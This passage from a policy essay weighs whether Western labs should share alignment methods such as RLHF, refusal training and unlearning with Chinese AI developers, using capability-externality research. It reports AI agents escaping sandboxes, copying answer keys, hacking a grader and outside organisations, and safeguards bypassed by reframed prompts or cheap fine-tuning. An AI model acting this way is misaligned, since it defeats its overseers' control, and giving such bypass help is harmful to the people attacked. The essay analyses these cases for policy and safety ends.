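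The training also lowered performance on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss the field calls an alignment tax. Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the final stage recovered most of it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, found that training models for both helpfulness and harmlessness improved performance on almost all its language tests. The training was also compatible with specialised skills such as programming in Python. A company that adopts the method for safety therefore loses little capability and may well gain some.

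### Did RLHF research speed up commercial AI?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping to make powerful AI safe. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and became a huge commercial success, some people in AI safety began to say that the research had done more harm than good. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023).

Christiano's defence starts with the field in 2017, when most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training a model on expensive human judgements was impractical. They were therefore not interested in the approach's deeper problems, such as answers that look good to a judge but are not, and models that behave well only until they have the power to do otherwise. He argued that researchers could hardly study these failures without first building the basic version. Later proposals such as debate,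 in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, also use the same parts.

In response to the charge that RLHF hastened dangerous systems by making AI more profitable, he argued that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as its commercial value grew. He also argued that holding back would have left the public unaware of what language models could do and made the eventual shock more abrupt. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

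Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF pipeline. Christiano thought that the chat format, easy access and years of unnoticed progress explained most of the success, and that training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

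Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than this suggests. Once Habryka explained that he was counting $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, Christiano was probably happy to agree. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks.

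The main remaining disagreement was whether training a model to imitate written examples would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for its hostile replies. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. The InstructGPT experiment is better evidence, and it partly supports both sides. Labellers preferred the model trained on written examples to GPT-3 with a good prompt, and preferred the RLHF model to both.

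Christiano's point that others would have developed the technique anyway matters more to the question of sharing with China than the number of weeks. If he is right, secrecy would have caused only a short delay, even in 2017. Alibaba's quick adoption doesn't show whether he is right, because OpenAI had already published the steps.

### Checkable answers and the Chinese reports of 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and a model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often avoid both problems by having software check the answer. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a paradigm shift and credits DeepSeek's R1 model with sparking wide interest in it.

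R1 used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In *DeepSeekMath*, this method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on a set of competition problems and from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on school arithmetic.

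*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, quotes DeepSeek's reasons for its choices. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the right format. It avoided a neural reward model because the model being trained might learn to game it. For R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered performance, a small alignment tax, but people found the reasoning easier to read. Readable reasoning also helps anyone who wants to check how the model reached its answer.

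A program can't check whether an answer is tactful or whether the model should have refused, so Chinese developers still need judgements of quality for such cases. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) combines three kinds of reward: fixed rules, a reward model that gives a score, and a language model that writes an evaluation. According to the report, rules are precise but narrow, scoring models are consistent but easy to game, and language-model judges are harder to game but less consistent. Z.ai also had experts write sample answers, because a model trained only on machine-written text tends to become wordy and formulaic.

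The same report lists three aims for this stage: basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks such as translation. Refusing dangerous requests isn't among them. The list shows that Z.ai uses preference training to improve its product, though it doesn't prove that the company neglects refusals. In the separate stage for mathematics, science and code, Z.ai removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement.

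*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional scoring model. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek writes rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, and the model being trained uses them to judge answers. DeepSeek trains the model's judging and answering together. The company reports better performance with only a small number of human annotations. If other developers get the same result, a large private collection of human comparisons is worth less than it was when OpenAI hired its contractors.

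### What Western labs can still withhold

Western labs can no longer withhold preference fine-tuning itself, because the equations are public and Chinese developers already use them. A ban on discussing RLHF with DeepSeek would therefore keep nothing from the company.

Labs can still withhold the method's inputs, such as comparisons and rubrics, and their techniques for detecting when a model has begun to fool its judge. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this in time, but argues that even a lead of months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

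Some of these refinements would help a rival more than others. A judge's rubric for which questions about pathogens a model should refuse would do little for the model's programming. A better way to stop models from fooling their judges would improve training on almost every task without a checkable answer, from legal advice to military planning. The examples used to train the San Francisco company's model to admit to a failing test would fall between these two in usefulness to a rival, since programmers would pay for that honesty.

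## Sorting safety methods by how much capability they pass on

A lab can share safety methods other than preference fine-tuning. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does little to improve a model's programming ability, and training a model to avoid gaining influence may make it slightly worse at its tasks. To sort these methods, the lab has to know how much capability each one passes on.

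### What a capability externality is

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) introduced the term in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* with the example of a researcher who wants to improve model A's score on a safety metric. The researcher could build model B, which is safer than A but otherwise no better, or model C, which is safer and also more generally capable. The externality is the gain in general capability from A to C. They use "general capability" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems.

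If a method moves a model's safety score from S₀ to S₁ and its capability score from C₀ to C₁, the externality is C₁ − C₀. A negative value is an alignment tax. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report both changes, and advise the more cautious ones to keep the externality close to zero. They consider capability's effect on overall risk unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

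The comparison also needs a baseline, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of anomaly detection shows. Anomaly detection means noticing when something is unusual, such as an input unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers ordinarily tend to be better at it, so a method that raises both accuracy and detection by the usual amounts adds no more safety than any other comparable gain in accuracy would. They show that researchers can also improve detection with little change in accuracy.

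Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two risks that a capability gain poses in a rivalry. It can advance the global frontier, meaning the best that any developer can do, or help a rival catch up. Suppose American labs already use the San Francisco company's method for honest reporting. Explaining it to DeepSeek would not move the frontier but would shorten DeepSeek's lag. If the method were new and the company published it, every developer could improve, and the lag might stay the same.

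A lab that shares an existing method should therefore worry mainly about helping a rival catch up. How much sharing helps depends on the recipient as well as the method. RLHF makes models much more capable, but sharing it would help Chinese developers little because they already use it.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

The direct way to measure an externality is to train two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and give both the same tests. Outsiders rarely have both copies, so they usually compare finished models and check whether the more capable ones also score higher on safety.

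*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for more than 20 safety benchmarks. It gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. The score was a weighted sum of the test results, after they were put on a common scale, with weights chosen by principal component analysis to make the models' scores differ as much as possible. It captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

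They then calculated the Spearman correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. The correlation is 1 if the two rank the models in the same order, −1 if in opposite orders, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They counted anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

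- **Rose with capability:** the quality of chat answers (0.79 on MT-Bench, 0.62 on Chatbot Arena), knowledge of everyday ethics (0.82), avoiding common misconceptions on TruthfulQA (0.81), and two question sets used in research on supervising very capable models (0.78 and 0.89).
- **Had a weak or slightly negative link:** three tests of social bias (between −0.37 and 0.33) and resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards (between −0.43 and −0.28).
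- **Fell with capability:** not telling users what they want to hear (−0.67), avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games (−0.50), and lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons (−0.88, −0.81 and −0.86).

Scores on about half the benchmarks mostly followed general capability, so a company could train a bigger model and advertise the higher scores as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The result can depend on the metric. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one standard measure correlated with accuracy at 0.96, and another, which removes the direct effect of accuracy, at only 0.20.

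These correlations describe benchmarks, whereas a lab shares methods. The 0.81 for TruthfulQA means that more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, not that training a model to avoid misconceptions makes it more capable. Still, a developer could raise the score through general improvement alone, so anyone offering a "truthfulness" method should check what else it improves. Where the correlation is low or negative, the safety property won't improve just because Chinese models become more capable, which makes outside help more valuable.

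### Measurements since 2024

Newer results are less clear. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured their general knowledge with two standard exams. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. It correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, but at only −0.16 when the team expanded the group to 40. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Both shifts could be due to chance, so neither kind of safety has a firmly established link with capability.

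The study also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. It can't show why, but the pattern would be expected if some companies use better safety methods than others and those methods are at least partly separable from capability.

In other cases, a safety score rises because the model has become more competent. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning for robots. From the weakest model to the strongest, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, while a measure of safe intention ranged only from 37.6 to 56.9 percent. Larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found that, across eight models tested as phone-use agents, general capability correlated at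 0.91 with one safety score and 0.24 with another.

Trends can also reverse between model generations. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model flattered users more than the smaller one, but in Gemini 3.0 the larger models were slightly better. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors and found five safer and four less safe. A lab therefore can't assume that an externality it measured two years ago is still the same.

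### What a recipient gains from each method

**Refusal training** teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. It makes the recipient's model harder to misuse and leaves its capabilities about the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a preprint in which changing about 1 percent of a model's weights more than halved the success of attacks while preserving the model's performance. The same review cites evidence that the protection is easy to remove, including a case where ten harmful training examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This weakness limits the benefit for Chinese developers in particular, since anyone who downloads their open-weight models can retrain them. Refusal training also helps the recipient commercially, because it makes cautious customers more willing to buy the product.

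**Input and output classifiers** are separate models that screen requests and answers, so they add nothing to the main model's abilities. Guest and Williams mention filtering as a way to reduce misuse without making a model more useful, but they warn that the two countries disagree about what misuse is. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold core socialist values. Engineers who can build a filter for disguised questions about pathogens could improve the recipient's censorship by retraining it to catch disguised questions about Tiananmen Square.

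Delaney, Guest and Williams note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that some work on resisting attacks is safer unpublished, because details of a filter also help people get past it. Joint work on testing filters and monitors is less sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues think it avoids the main risks of testing the models themselves, including advancing a rival's capabilities.

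**Removing hazardous knowledge**, also called unlearning, deliberately makes a model worse at certain dangerous tasks, so its direct effect on the recipient's capability is zero or negative. The weapons results in *Safetywashing* show the need for it, because this knowledge grew almost in step with general ability. The materials are more sensitive than the algorithm. To remove the knowledge needed to make a pathogen spread more easily, engineers have to specify what that knowledge is, and a good specification would also help someone who wanted to acquire it. A lab could therefore share the algorithm but withhold the specification.

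**Interpretability** research translates a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. It helps a recipient find dangerous behaviour, but also ordinary faults. Delaney and colleagues consider it relatively unproblematic to publish. Guest and Williams were a little warier a few months earlier, writing that safety-motivated interpretability work seemed to have helped models handle longer texts. Their main example was Hyena, an alternative to attention, the mechanism most language models use to relate each word to the others. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while Hyena's grows more slowly.

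*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) lists "evaluation on mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" among the influences on the design. This supports the modest claim that tests from interpretability research helped the designers judge their options. It doesn't show that they would have failed without those tests, and the results came from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Still, someone who shares interpretability work can't easily predict which parts will be useful for building models.

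Guest and Williams recommend three other areas in which sharing technical detail should pass on little capability.

**Anomaly detection** warns an operator early that a system has met unfamiliar conditions or is behaving oddly. Guest and Williams see it mainly as a safeguard whose false alarms can make a product slower or less convenient. It does add a little capability for some users, since a military drone that recognises unfamiliar conditions is a more dependable weapon.

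**Power aversion** means training a model not to collect money, access or influence that it wasn't told to seek. This may make the model less useful for tasks that require influence. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models did worse at avoiding power in the text adventure games, with a correlation of −0.46, so greater capability alone doesn't seem to fix the problem.

**Multi-agent safety** aims to keep AI systems safe when they interact with one another. Guest and Williams cite the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets as an example of the harm that even fairly simple algorithms can do when they interact. If a failure arises between an American system and a Chinese one, neither country can deal with it alone. Guest and Williams expect the research to add little capability because it improves the interaction rather than the individual systems. That argument is weaker for a company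 that sells teams of agents, since agents get more done together when they don't interfere with each other.

The case for these three areas rests mostly on reasoning, and Ren and colleagues found that verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks correlate with capability. Their study also left out anomaly detection. Western labs have less to offer in these areas than in others. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 were about improving human feedback, three about power-seeking and none about multi-agent safety. Unpublished work may have a different balance. But companies have an extra reason to study methods that improve their products, so labs have often done the least work on the methods that are safest to share.

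**Dangerous-capability evaluations** test whether a recipient's model has become dangerous. They can pass on capability because evaluating a model well means trying to get the best possible performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and was later built into some reasoning models.

A test can also be used for training. If software can check whether an attack on a browser worked, a developer can use that check as the reward in reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek did with mathematics. Sharing the test would then mean sharing part of the training set.

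Guest and Williams would separate tests of a model's offensive abilities, such as designing a bioweapon, from tests of its evasive abilities, such as copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. They consider the evasive tests safer to share because a rival has little use for a model that escapes its own operators. Even these tests carry some risk, since methods for measuring whether a model can survive and copy itself unaided could help someone build a better agent.

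### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues assessed cooperation in four broad areas: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each area, they considered whether it would advance the global frontier, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

Verification means confirming a claim that someone has made, such as how much computing power a training run used. It is fairly safe because the parties can limit it to facts they have agreed to reveal. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The main dangers are that inspectors see too much in a data centre, or that a partner hides a backdoor in the jointly built tools and later uses it to fake compliance. Developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws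 would reduce the risk of a backdoor.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a framework for deciding when a model is too risky to release. They score lowest on all four risks because they write down what the parties already know. However, governments and companies sometimes shape technical standards to their own advantage.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster shared for safety research could also train a weapon system, although sharing it would give partners a better chance of noticing. Sharing evaluations raises the elicitation problem described above and risks leaking national security information.

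Bucknall and colleagues rated the last four rows below. The other ratings are estimates based on the evidence above, for cases where the lab shares the method without its most sensitive data.

| What the lab shares | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Minimal | Minimal | Use for censorship |
| Input and output classifiers | Minimal | Minimal | Use for censorship; clues for evading the sender's filters |
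| Removal of hazardous knowledge | Minimal | Minimal | A list of what to remove could guide an attacker |
| Interpretability | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Uses in model design that are hard to foresee |
| Anomaly detection | Minimal | Minimal | Details of the sender's systems |
| Power aversion | Minimal | Minimal | Details of the sender's systems |
| Multi-agent safety | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Details of the sender's systems |
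| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Sensitive information: minimal to moderate; harmful action: minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Sensitive information: minimal; harmful action: minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Sensitive information: moderate; harmful action: moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Sensitive information: moderate; harmful action: minimal to moderate |

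Bucknall and colleagues call their ratings preliminary, and they did not try to rate the benefits. The two areas they rated safest contain no alignment techniques in the strict sense. A Chinese developer could sign a common protocol and submit to verification without learning anything about how to make a model honest.

### Sheehan's 25-to-2 rule

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, offers a rule of thumb for exchanges on testing and safeguards. If a technique made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The numbers are illustrative, and he gives no method for calculating them, but many supporters of sharing would accept the principle.

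The rule gives sensible answers in clear cases. The refusal method in the preprint cut successful attacks by more than half with no apparent loss or gain in performance, so it passes. RLHF would have failed in 2022, because labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a margin far larger than 2 percent.

Closer cases depend on what the percentages measure. Reducing the success rate of attacks from 40 to 30 percent or from 4 to 3 percent makes a model 25 percent safer, but the first change prevents ten times as many successful attacks. Capability gains are just as hard to compare. Rises from 50 to 51 percent and from 98 to 99.96 percent on an exam are both 2 percent gains, but few users would notice the first, while the second removes nearly every remaining error.

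On measures that put China's best models about 3 percent behind America's, a 2 percent gain would be two-thirds of the gap. A 2 percent gain in computing power looks trivial by comparison, because a developer whose computing power doubles every year adds that much in about ten days.

Sharing still reduces the harm from accidents under most readings. If a method prevents a quarter of failures, the added capability would have to make the remaining failures a third more harmful, on average, to cancel the benefit. This calculation doesn't apply to deliberate use by a rival state. A missile-guidance system that fails less often is safer for its operators but more dangerous to everyone else, so the 25 percent reduction in failures and the 2 percent gain in capability may both count against sharing.

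Someone also has to produce the estimates. The lab that invented the method knows most about it, but may want to protect a commercial advantage or look generous. A government tester such as CAISI has less commercial interest in the result, but would need access to the method. Either could get very different estimates by choosing different benchmarks, as the phone-use study shows. Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues initially found a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

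A safety method's effects on an American model may not carry over to a Chinese one. If the Chinese model has open weights, a Western lab can partly address this by downloading it, applying the method and measuring the changes in safety and capability before sharing the method. The developer's next model might respond differently, but the test would still be much better evidence than a guess.

Small gains add up. If eight methods each prevented a quarter of the remaining failures, together they would cut failures to about a tenth of the original number (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). If each also added 2 percent to capability, the recipient would be about 17 percent more capable (1.02⁸ ≈ 1.17). The real gains would probably be smaller, since some methods fix the same faults. Even so, a lab that approved all eight one at a time under Sheehan's rule could pass on much more capability than it would have agreed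 to share at once. Several labs sharing separately could do the same without knowing it, so someone would have to keep a running total for each recipient.

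## The argument for sharing, premise by premise

A lab that has estimated how much capability a method passes on still needs to know what good the method would do in China. Supporters of sharing seldom spell out every step of their argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. A serious failure of a Chinese model would harm people in other countries.
2. Western alignment techniques would make such a failure less likely.
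3. Chinese developers would use the techniques if they had them.
4. The reduction in risk is worth more than the capability passed on.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone can believe that a Chinese model might do enormous damage in Europe and still oppose sharing, because they think Z.ai won't use the method or the Chinese military will gain too much from it.

A failure can be an accident or misuse. In an accident, the model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. In misuse, it does what a harmful user asked for. A technique can work well against accidents and badly against misuse, so the second premise may be true of only one kind of failure.

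### Chinese models in American products

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese models, and published their findings on November 20. Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb's assistant runs on customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen and handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the findings, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

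Users often can't tell that a product contains a Chinese model. Anysphere released its Composer 2 model before disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The chairmen of the House committees investigating, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, point out that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. They compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to replace, though that equipment is easier to find than a renamed model inside another product.

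This helps the argument for sharing in one respect. If nobody can trace all the copies of a model, the best time to correct a fault is before release, and only the developer can do that. The chairmen, however, conclude that the US should build its own open-weight models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If that worked, Americans would be less exposed to faults in Chinese models, and the US would have less reason to help correct them.

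Wide use also doesn't necessarily lead to serious harm. A support assistant that invents a refund policy annoys a few customers. A coding model that hides failing tests could do more damage, because its mistakes end up in software that other companies install.

### How harm crosses a border

South Korea suffered a more serious case in the autumn of 2026, when someone used AI to help break into a series of banks and other financial firms. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that searches a network for weaknesses on its own, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Shinhan Bank alone reported that the attacker had exposed the details of about 25,000 customers, including incomes and loan limits.

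By mid-October the attacks had reached 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 3 percent, or 20 trillion won, in 11 days (Park 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Some of that drop may have been ordinary end-of-quarter movement.

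The case shows that misuse of a Chinese model can hurt people outside China, but it is weaker evidence that better Chinese safeguards would have protected them. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If DeepSeek's model had refused to help, the attacker might have relied more on the others. Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed by October 8, so poor defences probably made the attacks easier. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but nobody has established who it was.

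A model can also cause trouble without a malicious user. *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes how Moonshot's model escaped a closed environment in which a security firm was testing it. Instead of solving the task, Kimi K3 reached the open internet and copied the test's answer key from the code-sharing site GitHub. It didn't hack anyone, but people run copies of Kimi K3 in many countries, so a worse escape could start in any of them.

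Harm could also cross borders through things that countries share. Zhang and Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), worry about cyber incidents that spread through third countries, common software and global supply chains. They think this gives the US a security interest in narrow cooperation even if it doesn't trust China. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, give the example of a rogue actor who uses a language model fine-tuned in biochemistry to invent and release a pathogen. The resulting epidemic would spread regardless of which country the model came from.

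In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His warning concerned the most advanced models. If Chinese models stay four to nine months behind those, they would reach the same level between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028.

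The lag in cyber skills may be at the short end of that range. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the best closed models from four or five months earlier on a set of cyber tasks. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. It cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability. GLM-5.3 has since come close to matching one of those jumps. It reached roughly the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete attacks about five months after Anthropic announced that model.

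The first premise is therefore well supported for misuse on a modest scale, because such misuse has already happened. For a catastrophe, the premise rests on forecasts, though the routes by which one could spread do exist.

### Do the methods reduce harm where labs already use them?

The clearest support for the second premise comes from a comparison of safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple methods of bypassing safeguards worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time on GLM-5.3 but never on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The testers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the result. But government testers had already found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have invented the weakness.

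Some of the gaps look easy to close. Hackers got help from Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 by telling it, "I want to protect my company from brute-force attacks," according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A developer with good refusal training and a decent filter could probably stop that. Stopping a skilled attacker is harder, as Anthropic learned in June when a partner found a way around Fable 5's protections. The comparison also doesn't show which of Anthropic's methods accounted for the difference, which a lab would want to know when deciding what to share.

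The record on accidents is much worse. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader scoring its performance. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month, and Google's Gemini also went beyond the limits of its safety tests.

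OpenAI helped invent RLHF and has used it for years, yet its agents still broke into other people's computers in pursuit of a score. Western labs have no reliable fix for this behaviour to share. At most, they can offer methods that make it rarer, and nobody outside the labs yet knows by how much.

The methods may still be useful despite the incidents, since OpenAI's agents might have done worse, or done it sooner, without them. Kimi K3's escape was milder, but that may reflect weaker skills rather than better alignment by Moonshot. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in cyber tests, so it may have copied the answers because that was the easiest way it had to cheat. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. A Western lab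 could learn more by giving a downloaded Chinese model long tasks with opportunities to cheat, before and after applying its own method.

Accounts of the failures may be as useful to a Chinese developer as the methods. An engineer at Moonshot who learned exactly how OpenAI's agents escaped could check for the same weaknesses. But Zhang and Du note that a lab that reports a failure bears the burden itself and may show attackers where it is vulnerable.

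### What survives a download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. On ChatGPT, according to Axios, OpenAI will probably detect an attacker and ban them. None of these safeguards work on a model that an attacker has downloaded, because the attacker can run it without the filters on a machine the developer can't monitor.

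Refusals are trained into the model, so they come with the download, but an attacker can train them away. The House report puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. This is plausible, given how little it took to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails, and it is a small expense for a criminal gang hoping to rob a bank. Better refusal training would still deter casual users who don't know how to retrain a model or don't want to make the effort.

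Shared techniques are more likely to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse, because most users have no reason to undo the protection. Airbnb, for example, gains nothing by removing training that makes Qwen admit when it has failed to cancel a booking. Airbnb's own fine-tuning might weaken that training unintentionally, so there is reason to share tests as well as methods, which would let companies check their customised versions. Still, a method that makes a model more honest or less likely to cheat can be useful in thousands of copies that the model's developer will never see.

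Removing hazardous knowledge before release might hold up better against criminals, since they would have to put the knowledge back rather than just persuade the model to use it. That could work for some biology. It is less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities help defenders too.

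The surest way to prevent misuse of downloaded weights is to withhold the most dangerous ones. That is a business or government decision, though a dangerous-capability evaluation can inform it. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Chinese companies would keep more of their best models on their own servers, where Western filtering and monitoring methods would be much more useful to them.

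The second premise is therefore fairly strong for misuse of models that Chinese companies host themselves, but weak for determined misuse of downloaded models. For accidents, it is plausible but largely unmeasured.

### Hinton's case for sharing benevolence alone

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has given the best-known reason to think that labs could share alignment techniques without giving up much. In Shanghai in July 2025, he said that the techniques for training a benevolent AI that doesn't want to take control from people "may be moderately independent of the techniques required to make AI smarter" (China Daily, *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference*, 2025). If he is right, a country could share its alignment techniques while keeping the techniques that make AI smarter to itself.

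Hinton also thinks governments would want to share. No country wants AI to take over, he told Yicai Global, so one that found a good way to prevent it would be "very happy to share it with other countries". He suggested that each country do its own research and share the results with everyone. No country would then have to let a rival's engineers into its labs.

Hinton's argument covers only part of the risk. In the same Shanghai speech, he said he didn't expect countries to collaborate at all times against dangerous uses of AI. He relies on their shared interest in keeping AI under human control, which doesn't cover a criminal ordering an AI to rob a Korean bank, because that AI is still under human control.

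The main objection is that benevolence and intelligence don't separate cleanly, and RLHF is the obvious example. Brundage and Werner, who favour cooperation with China, reject a simple rule of competing on capabilities and sharing safety because the two are "deeply intertwined" in practice. They add that the two are also intertwined in nuclear technology, and rivals still reached agreements on it.

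Hinton's wording allows for this, since he said "may" and "moderately" and was talking about techniques that nobody has yet perfected. Power aversion is probably the closest existing match to what he has in mind, and it seems to add little to a model's abilities. But it could make the model more useful to its owner. For example, a general who trusts an AI system not to act outside its orders will give it more to do. Reliability is a large part of an AI's value, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't make the explosion any larger.

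A further difficulty is that if a developer is cautious because it fears losing control, a method that removes the fear may lead it to release more powerful systems sooner. Hinton could answer that this is acceptable as long as the method works, since the systems would stay under control. But a method that works in tests and fails later would be dangerous, because the developer would have given up its caution for little benefit.

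### A break-even formula

The four premises can go into one inequality. A lab should share a method when:

a × r × L > c

Here a is the chance that the Chinese developer adopts the method, and r is the fraction of the risk that the method removes if adopted. L is the expected loss outside China without sharing, which is the probability of a serious failure multiplied by the damage. The expected harm to the lab's own country and its allies from the capability passed on is c. The first premise is about L, the second about r and the third about a. The fourth is the inequality itself.

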